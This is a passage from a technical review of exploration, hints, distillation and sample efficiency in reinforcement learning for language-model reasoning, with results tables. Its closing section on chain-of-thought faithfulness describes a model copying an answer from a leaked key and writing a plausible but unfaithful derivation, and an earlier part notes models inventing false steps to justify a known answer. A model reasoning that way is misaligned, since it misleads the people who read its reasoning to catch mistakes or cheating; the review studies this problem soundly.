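Matrenok and colleagues conclude that no exploration mechanism has become established for training language models. The methods define novelty differently, and researchers have tested them on different models and tasks, with few direct comparisons. PKPO has been a baseline for KAPPO and MaxPO, but Tuyls and colleagues did not test RepExp against it, and Orney and colleagues compared Poly-EPO only with GRPO and their own added bonus.

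The choice also depends on how people will use the model. A higher pass@100 helps someone who can check a hundred candidate proofs automatically, even if pass@1 drops somewhat. A user who reads a single answer benefits only if the extra exploration during training also improves that answer, as it did on the ARC puzzles.

Most of these comparisons also rely on pass@k, which can rise without more varied approaches if the model solves hard problems more often with its usual method. Orney and colleagues ran the only study here that sorted correct solutions by strategy during training, and they used a four-billion-parameter model as the judge.

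## What happens when none of the model's attempts succeeds?

Rewarding varied approaches helps only if at least one of them works. A model trained with GRPO or Poly-EPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, and on a hard problem nearly every group contains only failures. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only 1.6% of the time.

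Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts, each with success rate $p$, contains both a success and a failure, as GRPO requires:

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

When the success rate $p$ is very small, the share of useful groups of $G$ attempts is about $Gp$, so doubling $p$ nearly doubles the number of useful groups. At a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 are useful. Help on a hard problem therefore only needs to make the model succeed occasionally.

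Problems that a model fails on every attempt can make up much of a training set. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 tries at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a standard training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per try. The model failed every try on more than half of the problems. Zhu and Han (2026) found a much smaller share in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, where Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 tries on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, or about 7%. They had kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 had already solved.

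A long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. But the model rarely learns to solve such problems through ordinary training. Zhu and Han followed their 147 problems through 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set. The share that the model could solve within eight tries rose to about 24% in the first 400 steps and then levelled off.

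### Why more randomness doesn't help

Qu and colleagues tried the usual exploration methods on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. An entropy bonus made hardly any more problems solvable than plain training did, and entropy grew out of control. Looser clipping did no better. Training for pass@k made the results worse, and larger values of $k$ made them worse still.

Training for pass@8 did help a great deal in Walder and Karkhanis's experiment on ARC puzzles, but their models could solve a few puzzles from the start, so training had some rare successes to reinforce.

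Adding easier problems in the hope that skills would carry over also backfired. Training on 256 hard problems alone brought pass@16 on those problems to 32.9%, but adding 256 easy problems to the training set brought it to only 23.8%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of problems that already earn rewards to dominate updates to the shared parameters.

### Starting from part of a solution

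POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, starts the model partway through a reference solution, such as one written by a person. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of the solution from which the base model succeeded at least once. If they found none, they used an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contained the problem, the opening as a hint, and an instruction to continue from it. On the ordered-pairs problem, the hint might be the factored equation, leaving the model to count the pairs. Half of the training prompts had a hint, and the other half gave the same problems without one.

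The table shows percentages measured without hints. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while HMMT is a separate high-school contest.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
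| Imitating the full reference solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| No hints, plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| POPE, plus 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

The gain from POPE remains when the hints are removed. But plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems accounts for most of the rise in pass@1, which means many of these problems were only slightly too hard for the model. Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems, as practical training sets do. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions made it worse at HMMT, probably because human solutions differ so much from the way the model reasons.

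The model never learns to copy the hint itself, so it's unclear why success with hints should carry over to the plain problem. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often restates or rechecks the hint as it works. These passages resemble text it could write without a hint, so reinforcing them makes the plain problem easier too. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them.

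With POPE, the model explores on its own only after the hint ends. It samples every token it learns from, but someone else has chosen how the solution begins. In the Countdown experiments, training had narrowed the model's choices most at the beginning.

### When the hinted problem is the wrong problem

A model trained on a problem with a hint may not learn to solve it without the hint. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, show this with a model that can use either a shortcut or a sound method. Suppose the shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while the sound method works 30% of the time either way. Training on the hinted problem favours the shortcut, so the model scores perfectly in training but gets zero when the hint is removed.

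Their method, OC-GRPO, samples rollouts with the hint but adjusts the update to suit the plain problem. It multiplies the advantage of each token $y_t$ by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x),\, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the plain prompt, $g(x)$ is the prompt with the hint and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the rollout. Text that the model would hardly have written without the hint gets little credit.

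For whole responses, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average weight of a successful hinted rollout is $p/q$, where $p$ is the success rate without the hint and $q$ is the rate with it. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, each success counts on average for 0.002 of a normal one. A group of 16 hinted rollouts has about eight successes, with a total weight of 0.016, which is also the average number of successes in 16 rollouts without a hint. An exact correction therefore gives the same average update as training without the hint. Its advantage is that the update can come from small contributions in most groups instead of one large contribution in 1.6% of them.

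In practice, the method applies the ratio to each token separately, so successes keep much more of their credit. A weight of 0.002 spread evenly over 500 tokens is about 0.99 per token. This makes learning faster, but it no longer matches the plain problem exactly.

The researchers trained each of three Qwen2.5 models on problems it had failed 64 times, and compared OC-GRPO with GRPO and their own implementation of POPE. The table shows pass@1 without hints, as a percentage.

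| Model size | Benchmarks: GRPO | Benchmarks: POPE | Benchmarks: OC-GRPO | Training problems: GRPO | Training problems: POPE | Training problems: OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 billion | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

OC-GRPO did best on the benchmarks at every model size, but POPE learned more of the hard training problems, especially at three billion parameters. This fits the calculation above, because the correction reduces the credit for successes that depend on hints. OC-GRPO's average pass@16 on the benchmarks was level with POPE's in the largest model and slightly below GRPO's in the two smaller ones, so there is little sign that it widened the range of problems the models could solve. The results for the smaller models come from single runs.

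The correction does prevent one serious failure. When the researchers left out the ratio and treated hinted rollouts as if the plain prompt had produced them, the gradients spiked and the reward collapsed.

### Explaining an answer that is already known

*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the correct answer as the hint instead of a reference solution. RLVR already needs this answer for its verifier. The model receives the problem and the answer and writes a chain of thought that connects them. Training then uses this chain of thought as a positive example. STaR's rationalization step did much the same, but Zhou and colleagues build the idea into GRPO and other reinforcement learning methods and analyse why it works.

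They give two conditions for a useful positive example:

- The example should be likely under the current policy.
- Its chain of thought should make the correct answer more probable than the model's existing attempt does.

A chain of thought $c_1$ is better than $c_2$ for a question $q$ with correct answer $a^\star$ if $\pi(a^\star \mid q, c_1) > \pi(a^\star \mid q, c_2)$. This comparison can rank two attempts even when both end in a wrong answer.

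An expert's solution usually meets the second condition but may fail the first. Zhou and colleagues argue that one training step on an example improves the model roughly in proportion to the example's current probability, so reinforcing a solution that the model would almost never write does little at first. Their proof covers a simplified case in which the gradients of different responses' logits don't overlap. Expert solutions can still help in practice. In Yue and colleagues' study, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. A large set of solutions written in a style that suits the model may help more than the one-step argument suggests.

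On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, ExPO did better than methods that used expert demonstrations. After training, the model does not need the answer in its prompt.

The weakness is that neither condition requires sound reasoning. A chain of thought that contains only "117" makes that answer very probable, and a model that knows the target can invent a false step to reach it. ExPO is still self-exploration because the model writes all of the reasoning, but it starts from a known answer and looks for a way to justify it.

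### Withdrawing the hints

POPE keeps the same hint for each problem throughout training, but a curriculum can shorten the hint as the model improves. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, write step-by-step solutions to their 147 unsolved problems. They removed the problems DeepSeek-V3.2 got wrong and kept the 128 with the shortest text. The base model's pass@8 on the 147 problems was 2.2% without hints, 34.0% with the first quarter of the steps, 53.6% with half and 85.4% with all of them.

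Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC) sets an upper limit on how many solution steps the model sees as a hint for each problem. If a solution has ten steps, the model at first sees a random number from zero to ten, so there is a 1 in 11 chance of no hint. If it sees four steps and at least half of its eight rollouts succeed, four becomes the new limit, and the chance of no hint rises to 1 in 5. The limit never goes back up. By the end of training, about 60% of the prompts had no hint, compared with 40% for AdaBack, an earlier method that lengthens the hint again after failures.

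Without hints, Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 averaged 36.8% on nine benchmarks before training. Training on all 2,000 problems with GRPO raised the average to 44.3%, while training on only the 128 hard ones raised it to 45.8% with AdaBack and 47.3% with MFC. MFC's lead over GRPO was larger when the model had many attempts. On 90 AIME problems, pass@256 was 57.8% for the base model, 60.0% after GRPO and 70.0% after MFC. MFC also led GRPO by ten points on this measure in a smaller model.

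A student that sees the teacher's steps may copy them into its response, and the reward would then reinforce the copy. To check whether the gain was only imitation, Zhu and Han trained the same base model on the 128 teacher solutions. Its average rose to only 39.8%. This control ran for 50 updates in about 15 minutes, while reinforcement learning ran for 1,200 steps over about 90 hours. The training loss had levelled off, so longer training on the same solutions might not have helped, but a larger set of solutions could have. Zhu and Han also didn't run GRPO on the 128 problems without hints. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, that kind of training accounted for most of the pass@1 gain on hard problems.

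Cai and colleagues combine imitation and reinforcement learning in three rounds. In each round, they sample up to 256 responses per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model learns to imitate them. They then train it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen by difficulty. Across five models and three benchmarks, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

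This is weaker evidence that the curriculum taught new reasoning, because some of the starting scores are implausibly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 tries. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of the same name solved 43.1% in 16 tries, even with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The low scores may come from the prompt or the token limit, and training could have raised them by teaching the model to finish its answers in the right format. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The study also didn't test imitation alone, so the separate effect of the teacher's solutions is unknown.

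### General advice instead of hints

Hints can also be so general that they reveal nothing about a particular problem. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, add one of five fixed instructions to some prompts. An instruction might tell the model to look for a symmetry that reduces the number of cases. In each group of eight rollouts, five each get a different instruction and three get none. Claude models proposed the instructions, and the researchers chose the set that helped Qwen3-4B solve the widest range of training problems.

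The model will not have these instructions when it is used, so training adds a second step to the usual reinforcement learning on prompts with instructions. This step makes the correct rollouts more likely under the plain prompt. When it also included the incorrect rollouts, the result fell to 12.9% below ordinary DAPO training.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 25.6% pass@1 without instructions over five runs, compared with 24.4% for DAPO, a relative gain of 5.0%. Without the second step, the method's score was 24.8%. With Qwen3-4B, the method scored 34.5% and DAPO 36.1%. The instructions had also lowered the larger model's pass@256 from 63.3% to 55.8% before any training, so it had less to learn from them.

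In the smaller model, the gain in pass@1 lasted without the instructions, but the wider range of solutions did not:

| Qwen3-1.7B | pass@256 without instructions | pass@256 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2 | 54.4 |
| After training with instructions | 47.5 | 50.8 |

This method is closer to pure self-exploration than the others so far, because the model has to work out every step and the answer itself. It also gives the model the least help, and it can turn a group of failed attempts into a useful one only if the instructions happen to suit the problem.

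### Using the solution only for grading

ExpRL leaves the prompt unchanged and uses the reference solution to give partial credit. A judge compares each rollout with the solution and scores it from 1 to 5, which the method converts to a reward between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the judge is a copy of the base model. On the ordered-pairs problem, a rollout that factors the equation but ends at 118 might get 0.75, while one that tests a few values at random gets 0. Both are wrong, but their rewards differ, so GRPO can learn from the group.

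A second version scores the solution after each section and uses the change in score as the reward. If the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, the second section gets +0.5 and the third gets −0.25. The first section gets its own score minus the final one, which is also −0.25, so the three rewards add up to zero.

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed 64 times. They then ran ordinary GRPO on the same problems, with no judge and a reward only for the final answer. The table shows pass@1 (%) after each stage.

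| First stage | AIME 2026, first stage | AIME 2026, second stage | HMMT 2025, first stage | HMMT 2025, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the solutions | 5.7 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 20.1 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| ExpRL, whole response | 57.5 | 61.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| ExpRL, section by section | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 48.1 |

ExpRL kept its lead over GRPO through a long stage without any partial credit. The base model started at 51.5% on AIME 2026 and 40.6% on HMMT. ExpRL had a smaller effect on pass@16. After the first stage, its section-by-section version reached 81.1% on AIME 2026 and 71.5% on HMMT, compared with 80.3% and 68.4% for the base model.

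The accuracy of the rewards depended on the judge having the right solution. Xiang and colleagues measured how often a four-billion-parameter judge scored a wrong rollout high or a correct one low, and averaged the two error rates. On mathematics, the average was 17.8% with the matching solution, 39.2% with no solution, and 50.4%, no better than chance, with the solution to a different problem.

Programming was an exception, with GRPO improving the model more than ExpRL did. On the LiveCodeBench coding problems, ExpRL raised an eight-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 36.5% to 41.9%, while GRPO raised it to 55.0%. Running a program gives a reliable reward, but partial credit is harder to judge because correct programs can look very different from one another and an unfinished one may not run.

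ExpRL fits the definition of self-exploration better than POPE, since the model writes its whole response from the plain prompt, without a hint. But the reference solution still influences which paths training reinforces. The judge gives credit for progress along the lines of that solution, so an unusual approach that fails near the end may score lower than a conventional one that fails earlier. ExpRL also needs someone to have solved the problem already.

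## How much experience does a model need to learn this way?

ExpRL can learn from a group of wrong answers, but it needs a reference solution and a judge for every problem. Many ways of learning from less experience involve a trade like this, so whether a method is efficient depends on what one counts. Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per unit of experience, and researchers use at least five units:

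| Unit | When it matters most |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | Problems with reliable answers are scarce |
| Rollouts | Responses are long, or the model has to run software |
| Verifier calls | Each check needs a person or a slow program |
| Computation | Hardware or time is limited |
| Attempts per solved problem after training | Many people will use the model |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a scarcity of outside supervision, such as expert answers, from a scarcity of experience that the model generates itself. A method can need less of one but more of the other. Training on a single problem needs almost no outside supervision but can take two million rollouts. RepExp reduced verifier calls by choosing which responses to check first, but it didn't reduce the number of rollouts.

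### One bit per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail verifier answers one such question per rollout. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Someone who sees the correct answer instead learns $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is more the less they expected it.

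| Success rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

This comparison, for an answer one token long, comes from *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The essay argues that even these figures make reinforcement learning look better than it is. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts from nothing spends most of its training in the top rows. Pretraining usually takes a language model past those rows before reinforcement learning begins, though not on the hardest problems.

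The information gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning is much wider for long responses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of human writing could provide up to about 15,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length provides at most one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating a long rollout takes much more computation than processing existing text.

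DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout's correctness reward carried at most one bit of information, so the 671-billion-parameter model received at most 5.3 million bits from these rewards, or about 0.7 megabytes.

This small amount of information can be enough if the model already has most of what it needs. Picking one approach out of 100 equally likely ones takes only 6.6 bits, however many tokens the approach takes to write out. This fits the evidence that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. These bits may also be more useful than bits from ordinary text. *bits per sample* points out that a web page may explain how to do a task, but it doesn't contain the reasoning that would teach a particular model to correct its own mistakes.

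### Keeping the success rate near 50%

DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, but only after the model has generated them, so it doesn't save the computation used to generate them. Yu and colleagues describe methods that filter prompts earlier. GRESO learns to skip prompts whose rollouts would probably all get the same reward, while SPEED-RL first generates a few rollouts per prompt and then concentrates on prompts of moderate difficulty.

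Many of the remaining groups are lopsided, with one success or one failure in eight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, give four reasons for aiming at a success rate of 50%:

- Each reward carries the most information.
- The group is most likely to contain both a success and a failure. For eight rollouts, the chance is 99%.
- There are more pairs of a success and a failure to compare, with 16 in an evenly split group and 7 in a group with one success.
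- The advantages are largest overall when each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the others.

The last reason holds only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which their training setup omits. With the division, the squared advantages have the same sum in every mixed group.

Prefix Sampling reuses the openings of the model's own rollouts. If one or two of eight rollouts succeed, the model writes new endings from partway through a successful one, which makes success more likely. If six or seven succeed, it starts from partway through a failed one instead, which makes success less likely. A controller lengthens or shortens the openings to keep the new success rate near 50%. The model trains only on the newly written tokens. Unlike POPE, the method needs no reference solution, but it can't help with a problem the model fails all eight times, because there is no successful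 opening to reuse.

The table compares each model's training with and without Prefix Sampling. The baseline already discarded groups in which all rewards were equal. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems. The last three columns refer to the point at which training roughly reaches the baseline's best score.

| Model and test | Useful groups per step | Steps | Seconds per step | Total hours |
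|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 30.9 → 39.8 of 64 | 410 → 290 | 2,353 → 2,146 | 268.0 → 172.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 25.9 → 36.7 of 64 | 300 → 170 | 1,597 → 1,405 | 133.1 → 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 61.0 → 77.7 of 128 | 260 → 190 | 628 → 699 | 45.4 → 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.0 → 80.2 of 128 | 230 → 140 | 775 → 757 | 49.5 → 29.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best score in half the time. Each step also took less time, because replaying saved actions on the software tasks is faster than generating new ones. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 27% fewer steps, but each took 11% longer, so total time fell by 19%. Zhu and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint eight times but did not repeat the training runs, so the exact speedups are uncertain.

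Most of the benefit seems to come from making easy problems harder. In the four-billion-parameter model, training accuracy levelled off after 211 steps in the baseline, 186 with head starts alone and 110 with both head starts and handicaps. It levelled off after 131 steps when all the openings were half the length of the original rollout, even though this version produced more useful groups per step than the adjustable one. The number of useful groups therefore doesn't fully predict how fast a model learns.

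### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation replaces the single reward with feedback on every token. A student model writes a rollout, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. In the version described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

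If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9. GRPO penalised every token equally in the ordered-pairs rollout that ended at 118, but a good teacher could reward the factoring and penalise the point where the solution failed to account for the shared origin.

Thinking Machines gives a similar example, a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases.

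The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on solutions from a teacher model.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | – |
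| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. The Qwen team also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. That evidence is weak, because each contest has only 30 problems and each increase is one extra problem.

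The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to produce the teacher. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps and used 50 to 100 times less computation, but it needed the teacher that the original 70 steps had produced. Thinking Machines concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for strategies, and that distillation can pass on a strategy with little computation once a model has found it.

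In on-policy distillation, the student still samples its own reasoning paths, so the method fits the broad definition of self-exploration. But it trains the student to match the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right, while a reward for correct answers doesn't limit the student to the teacher's ability.

### More feedback is not always better

The amount of feedback may not explain the advantage of distillation, because students still improve when most of it is removed. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained students on only one or two tokens per rollout, about 0.05% of the total. Across nine teacher-student pairs, training on the tokens where the two models disagreed most usually matched or beat training on all of them. Even training on one token chosen at random improved the student.

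Some of the best students also ended up further from the teacher's probabilities, so copying the teacher more closely can't be the whole explanation. The teacher must still grade every token to find the ones with the largest disagreement, so choosing tokens this way doesn't reduce the amount of grading. The result shows that a count of bits is a poor guide to how much a model will learn.

The student may not need to write its own responses either. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed only which model wrote the responses used for training. Across three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's, which take less compute because training can reuse them. The student's responses led to better results on harder versions of Countdown, but this advantage did not reliably last after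 further reinforcement learning.

### The model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), that information is the model's notes on its own attempts. The model first tries a problem and finds out whether it succeeded. It then writes a few bullet points about what went wrong or what helped. The teacher sees these notes before the problem and grades each token of a new rollout that the model wrote without them. Training moves the version without notes towards the version with notes, so the model doesn't need them afterwards.

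Including the time spent writing notes, the method took about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and did better than on-policy distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher.

The paper describes self-distillation as turning a single reward into feedback on every token. Each token does get a score, but on a mathematics problem the only new information from outside the model is whether the answer was right. The rest of the feedback comes from what the model already knows, which the notes help it apply. If the model misdiagnoses its mistake, the notes could make the feedback on every token misleading.

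### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem in each run. With the best problem, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

Even with a single prompt, the model learned from about two million rollouts. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts, and training ran for 2,000 steps.

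One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model usually reached the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048, without a mistake. It gave the correct value, about 12.7, in 57.8% of samples and the answer key's value, 12.8, in 6.3%. Only 12.8 was rewarded, so about 41% of groups of eight samples would contain a rewarded answer, enough for GRPO to begin learning.

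Changing the reward and the answer key shows how little of the gain depended on the problem itself:

| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Full method, answer 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full method, answer 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full method, wrong answer 4 | 57.0 |
| Full method, wrong answer 929725 | 64.4 |
| Reward for 12.8 alone, no entropy bonus | 71.8 |
| Entropy bonus alone, no reward | 63.4 |

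An entropy bonus with no reward produced 27.4 of the 38.8 points of improvement. For some problems and for the full dataset, much of the improvement came from fixing the format of the model's responses. Before training, one MATH500 response repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. But format doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Wang and colleagues found an additional gain for the sail problem, and rewarding the right answer worked clearly better than rewarding a wrong one.

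Test scores kept rising after the model had learned to answer the training problem almost every time. One reason may be that the model can still learn from occasional failures under GRPO. At 99% accuracy, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step would contain a failure. After 1,860 steps, the model's reasoning on the training problem mixed correct calculations with multilingual gibberish, but its responses to test problems remained readable.

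The result is weaker for models that have less to gain from cleaning up their output. Training on one problem raised average accuracy by 6.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length, but the full dataset's lead over one problem was larger. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 17.5% to only 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with the full dataset.

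*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. It also reports better results than training on larger datasets. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to train a student model on a single prompt, and after 5,120 rollouts the student roughly matched its teacher's AIME 2024 score. They warn that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that sees the same prompt repeatedly often memorises the answer, especially if the model is large.

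### How many rollouts per problem?

A fixed budget of rollouts can go to more problems per step, more rollouts per problem, or more steps. With 32 problems per step, about a million rollouts allow 4,096 steps at 8 rollouts per problem, but only 64 steps at 512 rollouts per problem.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best group size grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. Models trained with small groups improved quickly but plateaued earlier than those trained with larger groups. On problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved 30–60% of the time, groups of 512 worked best at large budgets, and going up to 2,048 brought no further benefit.

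The best group size was smaller on problems the model solved at most about 6% of the time. Large groups may help find rare successes, but they also use many rollouts on problems the model never solves. Smaller groups leave more steps for building on the successes the model does find.

The best group size also depended on the goal. Larger groups helped the model find at least one correct answer in four attempts on the hard problems, and mainly helped it answer correctly in all four on the easier ones. For problems the base model had failed 128 times, larger groups increased the chance of an occasional success but lowered average accuracy.

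In a simple bandit problem, smaller groups and more updates work better in theory. Cheng and colleagues think larger groups do better in language models because updates for different problems interfere with one another. With the same number of rollouts, training with small groups ended with more of the easier problems almost unsolved, while large groups spread the improvement more evenly.

Having fewer distinct problems limits how far this scaling can go. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to groups of 512. With 500 problems, the best size was 256, and groups of 512 caused overfitting, which worsened performance on new problems. This is consistent with the one-problem result, which compared final scores in a model that gained a great deal from better formatting. But it suggests that a small dataset limits performance when there is enough computation to train for longer.

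The number of rollouts is also an incomplete measure of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the number and length of rollouts, the number of updates, the size of the model and the compute needed to evaluate rewards as parts of one budget. A method that needs half as many rollouts saves no compute if each one is twice as long.

### When more exploration pays for itself

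Exploration during training saves attempts later. Suppose training takes $N$ rollouts, raises the success rate on a type of problem from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and makes each response $L$ times as long. If the answers are easy to check, training pays for itself after roughly

$$\frac{N}{1/p_0 - L/p_1}$$

solved problems. This leaves out the cost of the updates and the growing length of the training rollouts, so the true number is higher.

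With R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts and responses eight times as long, a model whose success rate rose from 0.1% to 50% would have to solve about 5,400 problems to save as much computation as its training used. A rise from 25% to 50% would never save computation, because two long attempts use more than four short ones. It could still be worthwhile for a user who reads only one answer and can't check it, since that answer would be right twice as often.

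These figures assume that the model can learn the problems at all. At a starting success rate of 0.1%, training may first need easier problems or hints. Extra rollouts will probably improve results fastest on problems the model already solves some of the time.

Distillation can let several models benefit from the same exploration. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning on its larger models and distilled the results into smaller ones. A developer whose model is already stronger than any available teacher can't rely on distillation, so exploration may be worth the compute even when each rollout provides less than one bit of information.

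## Does the reasoning that a model discovers explain its answers?

An ordinary verifier checks only a model's final answers, so training can make the model more accurate without making its written reasoning a better account of how it reaches those answers. This is a problem for anyone who reads a chain of thought to find a mistake or to see whether a model is cheating.

### What faithfulness means

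*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines faithfulness as the degree to which the steps in a chain of thought correspond to the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can have other good qualities without being faithful. Suppose the prompt for the ordered-pairs problem accidentally includes the answer key, and the model takes 117 from the key and then writes a derivation by factoring. The derivation is correct and readable, contains everything a reader needs to reach 117, and matches a textbook solution, but it is unfaithful because the model got its answer from the key.

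A faithful chain of thought can also lack each of these qualities:

| Quality | A faithful chain of thought that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The model forgets that the two lines share the origin, writes down exactly that calculation and ends at 118 |
| Readability | The model writes its real working in a mixture of English and Chinese, as R1-Zero sometimes did |
| Sufficiency for an outside reader | The model outlines its real method (factor, count both lines, remove the overlap) but leaves out the numbers |
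| Agreement with a supplied text | The model tests values one at a time and records this, while the reference solution factors the equation |

Some papers use "faithful" for one of these other qualities. *FaithRL* (2026) has a language model compare each sentence of the reasoning with a reference solution. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) calls reasoning unfaithful if it contains mistakes but ends in the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains models to use a search engine, and its faithfulness rewards depend on how well the reasoning fits the retrieved information and how well the answer fits the reasoning. A model could improve on any of these measures and still produce reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answers.

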